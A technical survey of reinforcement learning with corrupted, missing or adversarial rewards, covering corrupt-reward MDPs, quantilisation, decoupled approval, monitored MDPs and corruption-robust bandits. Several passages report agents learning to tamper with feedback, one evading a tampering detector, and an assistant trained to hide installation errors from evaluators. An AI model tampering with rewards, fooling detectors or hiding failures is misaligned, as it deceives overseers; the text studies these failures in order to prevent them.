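If an action can lead to different states, the agent cannot return to the same place at will. Wang, Wang and Kakade proved in 2021 that an agent may then need exponentially many episodes, even if Q* is exactly linear and the best action is better than the others by a constant margin. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a research blog post, cites their construction as one of the few that show a gap between learning from ordinary episodes and learning with a simulator. Random rewards alone cannot explain this result, because Du and colleagues' algorithm would solve the problem in polynomially many episodes if the transitions were deterministic.

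The blog post describes a related difficulty, the *double sampling problem*, which affects many practical algorithms. Suppose an action brings no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state that pays 0 or a state that pays 10 in the next step. Without discounting, the action is worth 5. An agent might judge its estimates by the squared difference between each value and the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The correct estimates give a mean squared difference of 25 in the first step, because the next state is worth either 5 more or 5 less than the action, and 0 in the second. If the agent instead values the two states at 2.5 and 7.5, each step contributes 6.25, for a total of 12.5, so it will prefer these wrong estimates however much data it has.

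If the agent could return to the first state and draw a second, independent next state, it could multiply the two differences instead of squaring one. Their product averages to the square of the mean difference, which is zero for the correct values. This is possible in a simulator but usually not in ordinary episodes.

Zero-mean noise in the reward does not cause this problem. It adds the same variance to the squared difference for every set of estimates, so it does not change how they rank. But the variance of the next state's value depends on the estimates, and the agent can reduce it by choosing wrong estimates.

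Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming *Bellman completeness*, which means that if the agent values the next states with any function in its class, the correct average of reward plus next value is also in the class. The blog post calls this assumption strange because adding a function to the class can make it false. It is an open problem whether learning can be efficient without it, even when the class contains Q* and a fixed data distribution covers all the states that matter.

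### Exact and sampled policy gradients

The speed of policy-gradient methods can also depend on exact information. Suppose the robot chooses the kitchen with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise chooses the hall, cleans for a minute and stops. The reward is exactly 0.6 in the kitchen and 0.3 in the hall, so the exact gradient of the expected reward is 0.3p(1 − p). If the robot starts at p = 0.5 and adds this gradient to θ 100 times, it still chooses the hall about 4% of the time. The gradient shrinks as p approaches 1, so the probability of choosing the hall falls only as 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

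The *natural policy gradient* corrects for this by dividing the gradient by p(1 − p), which measures how strongly the policy reacts to θ. Every step then adds 0.3 to θ. After 100 steps, the probability of choosing the hall is about one in ten trillion, and it keeps falling exponentially.

To calculate either gradient exactly, the robot must know the mean reward of both rooms. In a longer task it would also need the transition probabilities, so assuming an exact gradient is another way of assuming a known model. A robot that has to learn the rewards sees only the one for the room it chose. Its estimate of the natural gradient is 0.6/p after a kitchen run and −0.3/(1 − p) after a hall run. On average the estimate is 0.3, which equals the exact natural gradient.

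Since all the rewards are positive, however, each visit to a room makes the robot more likely to choose it again. If it picks the hall first, θ drops by 0.6 and the chance of picking the hall again rises from 50% to 65%. After another hall run it is 74%, then 81%. The chance of choosing the kitchen eventually shrinks by about a quarter with each further hall run, which is fast enough for these chances to have a finite sum. Multiplying the probabilities of the hall runs gives an 11% chance that the robot never tries the kitchen.

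The rewards in this example contain no error, so sampling the actions is enough to cause the failure. Smaller steps make the failure less likely, but no constant step size reduces its probability to zero. With steps a tenth as large, the chance of picking the hall every time is about three in a billion, and learning is ten times slower.

The ordinary sampled gradient does not have this particular problem. Its steps are proportional to p, the chance of choosing the kitchen, so they become small after many hall runs and p falls only as 1/t. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so the robot will try the kitchen again sooner or later. A method that abandons an action much faster than this risks never correcting an early mistake. Fast methods are safe with exact gradients because the robot knows the kitchen's reward without visiting it.

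Subtracting a baseline from the reward can also prevent the failure. With a baseline of 0.45, a hall run scores −0.15, so hall runs and kitchen runs both make the kitchen more likely. But a designer who doesn't know the rewards cannot be sure of choosing a baseline between them.

A baseline's effect on variance does not determine whether it will help, because the same amount of noise can have opposite effects depending on how it influences which action the robot tries next. At p = 0.5, baselines of 0 and 0.9 give estimates with the same mean and variance. With a baseline of 0, each visit to a room makes the robot more likely to return, and it can get stuck. With 0.9, each visit makes it less likely to return, so the robot always goes back to the other room eventually.

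The table lists what each result assumes about feedback and what follows without that assumption.

| Result | Premise about feedback | Without the premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic regret of UCB | right on average, with few extreme values | robust averages keep the logarithm; regret grows as 1/Δ^(1/ε) when the variance is infinite |
| Dynamic programming | known mean rewards and transition probabilities | the agent must estimate them; reward errors of size e cost up to 2e/(1 − γ) |
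| Regret bound of Azar and colleagues | known, deterministic rewards | bounded noise adds a smaller term; very heavy tails add one that eventually dominates |
| Regret bound for Q-learning with a bonus | deterministic rewards | the same |
| Constant regret of optimistic constraint propagation | deterministic rewards and transitions | one low reading can make the agent abandon the best action; other methods can average out reward noise, but random transitions can cost exponentially many episodes |
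| Exponential convergence of the natural policy gradient | exact gradients | with constant steps, the agent can settle on the wrong action |

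## 2017 to 2024: rewards that are wrong in particular states

If a sensor is always wrong in one state, averaging its readings does not help. The bound of 2e/(1 − γ) does not help either, because the error e can be as large as the whole reward scale. Everitt and colleagues asked what an agent can still learn in this situation.

Their *corrupt reward Markov decision process* is an ordinary decision process with a corruption function g, which turns the true reward in each state s into the observed one:

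observed reward in s = g_s(true reward in s).

In most states g_s leaves the reward unchanged. For the house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower, g_shower turns every true reward into 1. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it doesn't know the true rewards or g, which stays the same throughout the run. It knows only a class of processes that includes the real one. Its performance is measured by its worst-case regret over that class, in true reward.

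### The No Free Lunch theorem

Suppose the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, with rewards in equal steps from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half of the largest regret that any policy can have. The proof pairs each process with its mirror image:

1. Replace every true reward r with 1 − r, and replace the corruption g_s(x) with g_s(1 − x). The two reversals cancel, so the observed rewards stay the same.
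2. The agent therefore receives the same data in both processes and behaves in the same way. If it collects a true reward of T over t steps in the original, it collects t − T in the mirror image.
3. Let M and m be the largest and smallest totals that any policy can collect in the original. The largest total in the mirror image is t − m.
4. The agent's regret is M − T in the original and (t − m) − (t − T) = T − m in the mirror image. These add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m.

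The largest regret any policy can have in the original process is M − m. Applying the argument to the process where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

For example, the cleaning robot observes rewards of 0.6 in the kitchen and 0.3 in the hall. In the mirror image, the true rewards are 0.4 in the kitchen and 0.7 in the hall, but the sensor changes them to 0.6 and 0.3. A robot that always cleans the kitchen loses nothing in the original and 0.3 a minute in the mirror image. If it divides its time equally between the rooms, it loses 0.15 a minute in both cases, ignoring travel time, and no policy can keep both losses below that.

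The worst-case loss grows with the number of rooms. Any true reward function fits the observed rewards, so the best room may be the one the robot visits least. With ten rooms, the robot spends at most a tenth of its time in its least-visited room. If that room's true reward is 1 and all the others are 0, the robot loses an average of at least 0.9 a minute compared with staying there. Choosing rooms at random keeps the worst-case loss to 0.9 a minute, which agrees with the paper's conclusion that no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about the corruption.

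### Why a Bayesian agent can still fail

Everitt and colleagues therefore restrict the class of problems they consider. Their *limited corruption* assumption divides the states into safe ones, where the designers have made sure the reward is correct, and risky ones, at most q of which have corrupt rewards. Safe states might be those in the laboratory where the robot was built.

They also assume an *easy environment*. The agent can reach every state from every other and stay in any state indefinitely. For every x between 0 and 1, at most a fraction x of the risky states have a true reward below x, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more. This excludes tasks in which only one state is good and the agent observes a corrupt reward of zero there.

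The paper tests two Bayesian agents, which begin with a probability for each process in the class and update these probabilities as they learn. One maximises observed reward, while the other maximises true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. With n risky states, both can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step even if only two states are corrupt.

Suppose ten risky rooms have readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The agent that maximises observed reward stays in the room that reads 1.0. In one possible world, this room has a true reward of 0.1, while the room that reads 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two rooms are corrupt and all the assumptions hold, but the agent gets 0.9 less reward a minute than it would in the best room.

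The agent that maximises true reward might distrust the highest reading and prefer the room that reads 0.9. But in another possible world with the same ten readings, that room's true reward is 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 again has a true reward of 1. A world like this can be constructed for any room the agent prefers, and further visits can't help the agent distinguish the two worlds, because the readings are identical in both.

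This is a worst-case result. If the agent initially assigns such worlds a low probability, and is correct to do so, it will do well on average. A designer can't rely on that in cases like the shower, where the corrupted reward itself makes the state attractive.

### Checking a state's reward from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other reading to show when the observed reward is too high. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled feedback*, in which the agent receives a report in each state on the reward of a randomly chosen state, possibly a different one, though some reports may be blank. They assume that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the report, as with a faulty sensor. They also assume that reports received in safe states are always correct and that at most q other states distort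 reports.

If at most q states give wrong reports, the agent can find the true reward of a state from reports made in a safe state or in more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the reports are wrong, so the majority is right.

Suppose there are two rooms, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent that observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the hall can't tell whether both readings are correct or one is wrong, so three of the four possible reward functions remain. An agent with decoupled feedback might be told in both rooms that the kitchen's reward is 0 and the hall's is 1. These reports could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt, so the agent knows the true rewards. Two sources are enough here because they agree, but more than 2q sources guarantee an answer even when they disagree.

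An agent that meets the condition for every state learns all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and the regret per step of the Bayesian agent that maximises true reward then tends to zero. The paper's bound on the time is very loose, because it assumes that the agent finds the reports by wandering at random:

4D × A^(2D) × S³,

for S states, A actions and an average of D steps between the two states farthest apart. The bound is 128 steps for the kitchen and hall, but about 21 billion for ten rooms with four actions and D = 5.

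Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations can meet the condition, because an agent can receive them in the laboratory. Stories about human behaviour might also meet it, since an agent can hear about any situation in many different places. Watching a person act is less reliable, because a person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. In the paper's example, a person in state 2 tries to leave, but the agent always misreads this as trying to stay. The attempts succeed only half the time, so the outcomes fit both interpretations. The agent concludes that the person likes state 2, so it stays there permanently.

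The condition does not cover an evaluator who is wrong about the state being judged. If the robot's owner believes that standing in the shower is useful work, the robot will receive the same wrong feedback in every room, so a majority vote will also be wrong.

### Quantilisation

An agent with no other source of information can protect itself by optimising less. Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation* in 2016, and Everitt and colleagues adapted it to corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least τ, picks one at random and stays there.

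Suppose there are n states, all risky, and L of them are on the list. In the worst case, all q corrupt states are on the list with a true reward of 0, and the others pay exactly τ. The expected true reward is then τ(1 − q/L). In an easy environment L is at least (1 − τ)n, so the agent can expect at least

τ (1 − q / ((1 − τ)n)).

A higher τ raises the reward of the honest states on the list but shortens the list, so the corrupt states make up more of it. The best choice is τ = 1 − √(q/n), which limits the average regret per step to

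1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, τ is 0.97 and the regret is at most 0.06.

In the ten-room example with q = 2, τ is 0.55, and the agent picks one of the five rooms that read 0.6 or more. If the room that reads 1.0 is really worth 0.1, the expected true reward is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.1)/5 = 0.62. The expected loss is 0.38 a minute, compared with 0.9 for an agent that chooses the highest reading. If all the readings are correct, the expected loss from quantilisation is 0.2 a minute.

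Adding random actions does not give this protection. Suppose one door leads to an honest room with a true reward of 0.9, while 99 doors lead to a corrupt room where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. An agent that picks doors at random finds the honest room 1% of the time. A quantilising agent picks at random between the two rooms, so it finds the honest room half the time.

Most real agents can't earn a high reward by staying in one place, so they have to choose among policies. Choosing among many policies would be no safer if they all collected their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent choose among policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states, and favour policies with larger sets. Their general agent must first estimate the value of every fixed policy, and an environment with only 25 states and five actions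 has about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic policies. They present this agent for theoretical purposes only.

The researchers tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

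| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softmax exploration | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| quantilising, τ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| quantilising, τ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| quantilising, τ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in all three cases, because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilising agent that chose evenly between the corrupt tile and the goals would earn a true reward of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goals. The results for two and four goals are close to these values. With one goal, the agents with higher thresholds did much worse, so they cannot have been choosing evenly. The regret bound, which would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64, does not apply to this grid, where most tiles are worth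 only 0.1. Results also varied greatly between runs, because an agent that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays there.

### Rating one action while taking another

Reports on random states can be wasteful because the agent seldom visits many of those states. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, instead have the agent ask about actions in its current state. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and uses the rating to update its policy only for the rated action. The rating, called *approval*, already accounts for an action's later consequences, so the agent tries to maximise only the current rating.

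The guarantee assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, whichever action the agent asks about. Suppose the robot spends half its turns cleaning, which the supervisor rates at 0.6, and half pressing a button, which the supervisor rates at 0 but which adds 5 to the rating that arrives next. If the robot asks about the action it takes, it receives 0.6 for cleaning and 5 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button.

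With decoupling, the button raises half of the ratings for cleaning and half of the ratings for pressing. The averages are 3.1 and 2.5, so cleaning keeps its lead of 0.6. The average policy-gradient update is therefore the same as it would be without the button, and the systematic error now behaves like zero-mean noise. The variance of the updates is about 157 times as high, which slows learning, but the extra variance disappears as the robot stops pressing.

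Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for Q-learning. Their agent requests ratings for some actions more often than others, and it can converge to tampering unless the algorithm corrects its step sizes to compensate. With the correction, the differences between its estimates converge to the differences between the true ratings.

Other kinds of tampering can defeat the method. If the button raises only the ratings for pressing it, decoupling does not remove the advantage of pressing it. If the button replaces every rating with the same number, the ratings contain no information during the tampering. The supervisor must also know the task well enough to foresee an action's consequences, but need not recognise tampering.

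The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, so the agent could tamper with the feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. The table gives the share of episodes with tampering and the average true return.

| Agent | Tampering | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| standard, with observed reward | 78% | 1.0 |
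| standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| standard, with rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% probably reflects accidents. Decoupling brought the policy-gradient agent down to the same level. However, most of the improvement over the standard agent came from using approval rather than from decoupling. An agent that maximises only its current rating has no reason to seek out the blocks, and Uesato and colleagues found that it tampered only when it came across them on its way to the apples. They warn that this benefit probably depends on the task. The approval also came from a network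 they had trained on true rewards, so the supervisor was much better informed than a person might be.

The detector had caught every episode of tampering by a separately trained agent. The agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Rewards that the agent cannot always see

Feedback can also be missing. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) describe a household robot that gets feedback from its owner. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no feedback, but the spill is just as bad. If it records missing feedback as zero, it can learn that spilling water is harmless when nobody is at home.

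Their model adds a second process, the monitor, to the ordinary one. The monitor has its own states (such as whether the owner is at home), actions (such as calling the owner) and rewards (such as the cost of the call). It determines whether the agent sees the true reward, a distorted version of it, or a symbol meaning that no reward is visible. The agent aims to maximise the sum of both processes' rewards, including those it does not see.

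The monitor's state doesn't affect the true reward for a spill, so what the robot learned while the owner was home still applies when the robot is alone. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a supervisor leaves the room. The task stays the same because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. The agent also knows which state it is in, unlike an agent in a partially observable process.

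Parisi and colleagues note that an optimal policy always exists in this model, but the agent may be unable to learn it. If nobody ever judges the robot's work in the cellar, two tasks that differ only in the cellar's rewards give it the same data. In the extreme case, the agent never sees any reward, which *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls hopeless.

Optimistic methods that work for bandits may fail even when the agent can make every reward visible, because they assume that trying an action reveals its reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can end the episode by collecting a small coin nearby or a large coin farther away. It sees the coins' rewards only if it has pressed a button, which lowers its total reward. An optimistic agent gives both coins the same high value and takes the nearer one. It doesn't see the reward,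 so its estimate stays high and it makes the same choice in the next episode. To find out that the large coin is better, it must first press the button, although pressing it is never part of the best policy.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who judge an agent's work may themselves lack information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of runs and a program infers a reward function from their choices. In the usual model, a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

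1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where G₁ and G₂ are the true returns (total discounted rewards) of the runs, and β measures how consistently the person chooses. If the person sees everything, enough comparisons determine all the returns up to an added constant. The random inconsistency in the choices therefore does no lasting harm.

Lang and colleagues model a person who sees only part of what happened in each run, forms a belief about the rest, and compares runs by their average returns under that belief rather than by their true returns. A standard algorithm that treats these averages as true returns will favour runs that look good to the person.

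In one of their examples, a software assistant has to install a package and can either leave error messages in the log or suppress them. The numbers below are illustrative. The variable h is the probability the person assigns to a hidden failure when the log has no message about the package.

| Outcome | Log | True return | Return the person expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| installation succeeds | success | 2 | 2 |
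| installation fails openly | error | −1 | −1 |
| installation fails, error hidden | nothing | −2 | −2h |
| assistant skips the installation | nothing | 0 | −2h |

If installation succeeds half the time, an assistant that shows errors has a true value of 0.5, and the person also judges it to be worth 0.5. An assistant that hides errors has a true value of 0, but the person judges it to be worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2h = 1 − h. If h is below 0.5, training will teach the assistant to hide errors.

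If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a suspicious evaluator may think the assistant skipped the installation. The assistant can then get a better judgement by producing a long, detailed log, even though the evaluator would rather not read one.

Lang and colleagues call these failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*, and prove that at least one must occur under certain conditions. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the person overestimates a policy's runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which the person underestimates them. Then

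judged value − true value = E⁺ − E⁻.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls this difference the evaluation error. If training produces a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, its evaluation error must be larger than the best policy's, so either E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. Deceptive inflation is a rise in E⁺ together with a higher judged value, and overjustification is a fall in E⁻ together with a lower true value. The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation.

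The evaluation error occurs because the person's belief does not depend on which policy the agent follows. A perfect reasoner who knew the environment and the policy exactly would judge the policy's average value correctly, even without seeing anything.

If a designer knows what the person believes after each possible observation, the program can take those beliefs into account, but the true returns may still be uncertain. Suppose that after a success message the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant suppressed errors. Returns of 2 for both kinds of success give the same feedback as returns of 0 for an ordinary success and 10 for a success with errors suppressed, because both pairs average 2 under this belief. With the second pair, the best policy is to suppress errors, and more comparisons can't show which pair is right.

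Lang and colleagues show that this *ambiguity* consists of exactly those changes to the reward function that alter the returns but leave the expected return the same under every belief the person may form. In the example with the detailed log, there is no ambiguity, so the feedback determines the returns up to a constant. They also prove that without ambiguity, small mistakes in the designer's model of the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

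They compared the two methods in four simulated cases, using an artificial evaluator whose beliefs they knew. The standard method never found the best policy, while the method that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three cases. In the fourth, it still learned to hide errors because of the ambiguity. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attribute that success to luck.

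## 2018 to 2024: rewards altered by an adversary with a limited budget

In the budget model of Lykouris and colleagues, C caps an adversary's total changes. The model describes errors that stop after a while or affect only a small share of the data, so correct readings eventually outnumber false ones. A sensor that is permanently wrong in one state is a different problem, because further visits only repeat the error.

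### Two problems called adversarial

Theorists also use "adversarial" for an older problem in which the rewards are real but can change arbitrarily over time. In an adversarial bandit, they can change from round to round, and the learner tries to maximise their total. EXP3, an algorithm from 2002, chooses arms at random and favours those that have given high rewards. With K arms and T rounds, its regret against the best single arm is of order √(KT), however the rewards change. In an *adversarial Markov decision process*, the reward function can change in every episode while the transition probabilities stay fixed. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that the best regret bounds for this problem almost match those for a fixed reward function.

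When rewards are corrupted, the goal is to do well on the clean rewards, which the learner may not see. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives an example of how this differs from doing well on the observed rewards. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but in each round the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2. The observed reward of each arm is then 1 half the time, so no learner can tell the arms apart.

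Over a million rounds, the learner picks the wrong arm about 500,000 times and loses 500,000 in clean reward. Its expected regret in altered rewards is only about 400, because neither arm did much better than the other in those rewards. EXP3's guarantee holds here, but it applies to the altered rewards, which nobody wants to maximize. An advertising platform doesn't profit from a bot's clicks, so Gupta and colleagues consider clean rewards the right measure for click fraud.

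### How a small budget misleads a learner

*Active arm elimination* is a standard bandit algorithm that tries all remaining arms in turn. It permanently drops an arm when the arm's average reward is so far below another's that their confidence intervals no longer overlap. Suppose two advertisements have click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the intervals extend √(log T / n) on either side of the average after n tries. If a bot network hides every click on the better advertisement, its average is 0 and the other's is about 0.5. With T = 1,000,000, the algorithm drops the better advertisement after about 222 tries of each.

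The adversary has then changed about 133 clicks. It can stop, because the algorithm will never show the better advertisement again and will lose about 100,000 clicks over the rest of the run. (Research on *reward poisoning* studies such attacks from the attacker's side.)

A learner that knows C can prevent this. The average of n altered rewards is the average of the clean rewards plus the sum of the changes divided by n, and that second part is at most C/n in either direction. Lykouris and colleagues therefore extend each interval to

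√(log(2KT/δ) / n) + C/n,

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then never drops the best arm.

The wider intervals reduce reward even if nobody tampers. With the noise term √(log T / n) alone, the two advertisements need about 5,500 tries each before their intervals separate, which gives a regret of about 550. Adding C/n with C = 1,000 raises the number of tries to about 33,600 each and the regret to 3,360.

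The extra regret is proportional to C. If an arm is worse than the best one by Δ, the term C/n becomes small compared with Δ after a constant multiple of C/Δ tries. Each try loses Δ, so these tries add a constant multiple of C to the regret.

No learner can avoid a loss of order C. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the adversary can swap the rewards at random during the first 2C rounds only. The swaps use a budget of about C, and the learner loses about C because it has to guess in those rounds. Gupta and colleagues point out that this works for any C up to T/2, even if the learner knows C in advance.

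### When the learner does not know C

A platform seldom knows how many false clicks to expect. Lykouris and colleagues deal with this by running about log₂ T copies of active arm elimination, called layers, where T is the number of rounds. A million rounds require about 20 layers. In each round, the learner picks one layer at random, with probability 2^−ℓ for layer ℓ.

The tenth layer runs about once in 1,024 rounds, so an adversary with a budget of 1,000 gets only about one unit of tampering into it on average. Slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to protect it. The adversary can't target this layer because it must choose its changes before the learner randomly draws which layer to run. When a slow layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too, which corrects their mistakes.

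Ignoring logarithms, this correction takes about C/Δ² rounds, because the tenth layer needs about 1/Δ² tries to identify a bad arm and gets only about one try every C rounds. Meanwhile, the faster layers may keep choosing that arm and lose Δ each time, for a total loss of about C/Δ. With a gap Δ of 0.1, this loss is ten times the budget C. The full bound also multiplies C by the number of arms K.

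Gupta and colleagues removed the factor 1/Δ with an algorithm called BARBAR, which never drops an arm for good. It works in epochs of increasing length:

1. The learner estimates each arm's gap from the previous epoch alone.
2. It plans a number of tries for each arm proportional to 1/(estimated gap)², so arms that look bad get few tries but never none.
3. It makes these tries in random order, then discards the old estimates and starts again.

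The random order protects arms that the learner rarely tries. Suppose the adversary spends C′ during an epoch of N rounds, and the learner tries an arm n times. Only a fraction n/N of the tampering is likely to fall on those tries, so it adds about C′n/N to the arm's total and shifts the average by about C′/N rather than C′/n. The adversary must therefore spend about ΔN to make a bad arm look good. The learner tries that arm at most about 4N times in the next epoch, so the damage is at most a few times what the adversary spent.

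Adding this up over all arms and epochs gives a regret of order

KC + (sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms),

ignoring logarithms. BARBAR can really lose KC. If the adversary hides the best arm's rewards for a whole epoch, all K arms look equally good, and the learner tries each of them about C times in the next epoch. The factor K disappears if the learner knows C or the smallest gap, or if all the tampering comes at the start. Gupta and colleagues left open whether it can disappear in general.

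The result describes how regret grows but gives little information about its size in a run of ordinary length. The published algorithm multiplies its planned number of tries by 1,024 times a logarithm. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, it would try both arms equally often for the first million rounds and accumulate a regret of 50,000. A practical version would need much smaller constants.

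### Episodes with several steps

In a decision process, an adversary can also change the transitions, meaning where actions lead. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, give the example of patients in a clinical trial who don't follow their prescriptions. The budget matters more for transitions than for rewards. According to Wei and colleagues, earlier work showed that when transitions can change without limit, no learner can guarantee that its average regret per episode will shrink to zero.

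Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues were the first to prove a guarantee for learners that see only the results of their own actions when both rewards and transitions may be corrupt. They count the corrupt episodes, so C = 50 means the adversary completely controlled 50 episodes. They also use layers, but choosing at random among the remaining actions no longer works, because a learner that did so would almost never open a 30-step combination lock, for example. Their layers therefore combine elimination with the optimistic bonuses that guide exploration in ordinary reinforcement learning, and share estimates with one another.

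The learner doesn't need to know C, but its regret over T episodes can be as large as

(1 + C)√T + C²,

leaving out logarithms and factors for the numbers of states, actions and steps. The budget multiplies √T here, so even a few corrupt episodes weaken the guarantee.

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, made the corruption term additive. They measure the size of the changes instead of counting episodes, with separate totals Cr for rewards and Cp for transitions. Their main algorithm applies BARBAR's method to whole policies, treating each one as an arm, and has a regret of order

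√T + (1 + Cp)(Cp + Cr).

If the transitions are clean, the second term is Cr. When the budget is unknown, the algorithm limits exploration to the number of episodes it should take if there is little corruption. Exceeding that limit indicates more corruption, so the algorithm repeats the exploration.

This method is far too slow for practical use, since even a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps has 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, deterministic policies. The bound also assumes that the adversary chooses its corruption before seeing the learner's policy. For an adversary that sees each action first, Chen and colleagues give a second algorithm with regret of order √T + (Cp + Cr)².

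### Reaching √T + C

Wei and colleagues reduced the regret to order √T + C without needing to know C, for tasks with finitely many states and actions. They ran several copies of an existing algorithm that works well when given a correct upper limit on the corruption, and gave each copy a different limit.

For a million episodes, the first copy is designed for a budget of about 1,000, the second for 2,000, the third for 4,000, and so on. Starting lower would not help, because the regret bound already contains √T, which is 1,000 here. The first copy runs in about half the episodes, the second in a quarter and the third in an eighth. A copy that runs in a quarter of the episodes meets about a quarter of the corruption, so the second copy has to withstand only about 500 of the 2,000. All the copies therefore need roughly the same protection, and those designed for larger budgets add little regret.

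The learner then compares how much reward the copies collect, adjusted for how often each one runs. If the budget a copy assumes is correct, a theorem caps its regret. A copy that falls behind a more cautious one by more than this cap and chance allow must have assumed too small a budget. The learner can detect this without measuring the corruption directly, and it then drops that copy and restarts with the rest.

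Their more elaborate version replaces √T with 1/Δ when 1/Δ is smaller, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policies. Both versions assume that the adversary chooses its changes for each episode before it knows the learner's choice.

Results are weaker for tasks with too many states to list separately. For a broad class of such tasks, Wei and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √((1 + C)T) and leave open whether √T + C is possible. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) has a similar bound for *contextual bandits*, in which the learner receives some information, such as a user's profile, before each choice. With at most C corrupt rounds, the bound is of order √(T(C + log |F|)), where |F| is the number of candidate reward functions. The designer needs to know C to set the amount of exploration.

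### Giving uncertain data less weight

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) gives an additive bound for general classes of models. Like Liu and colleagues' algorithm for noisy sensors, the learner keeps the candidate models that fit the data well and follows the best policy for the most promising one. The reward function is known and exact, so the adversary can corrupt only the transitions.

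A false observation does the most harm in a situation the learner has rarely seen, because few other observations contradict it. Ye and colleagues therefore measure how much the remaining models' predictions differ in each new situation, relative to how much they differ on past data. If this uncertainty exceeds a threshold, they give the observation proportionally less weight. The harm an observation can do is roughly its uncertainty times its corruption, divided by the factor that reduces its weight. That factor grows with the uncertainty, so the harm stays below a fixed multiple of the corruption.

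The resulting regret is of order √T + C, up to factors that depend on the episode length and the complexity of the model class. The adversary may act after seeing the learner's action, but it can't send the learner to a state that the action could never lead to.

Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For *linear* models, in which d features determine the transitions, and episodes of H steps, some tasks force every learner to lose at least

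(H − 2)(d − 1)C / 64

in expectation, even if it knows C, provided the run is long enough. With 10 steps and 9 features, this is exactly C. The bound grows with H and d at the same rate as the corruption term in the upper bound, so longer episodes and richer models really do make corruption more expensive.

The designer needs C, or a guess at it, to choose the threshold. A guess of at least C replaces C in the regret bound, but with a lower guess the bound is only of order T. A guess of about √T adds little to the regret and protects against any budget up to that size. Wei and colleagues' method needs no guess, but it covers only the weaker adversary.

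### Newer bounds and what they measure

Research from 2026 mostly refines these results. In *linear bandits*, each arm has d features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. When the weights are fixed, the known upper and lower bounds on regret match at order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors, according to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026). The paper covers both kinds of adversary together, one that changes the weights arbitrarily and one that falsifies the resulting rewards. An earlier algorithm for this problem had a regret bound whose first term was √d times as large as d√T, or 10 times as large with 100 features.

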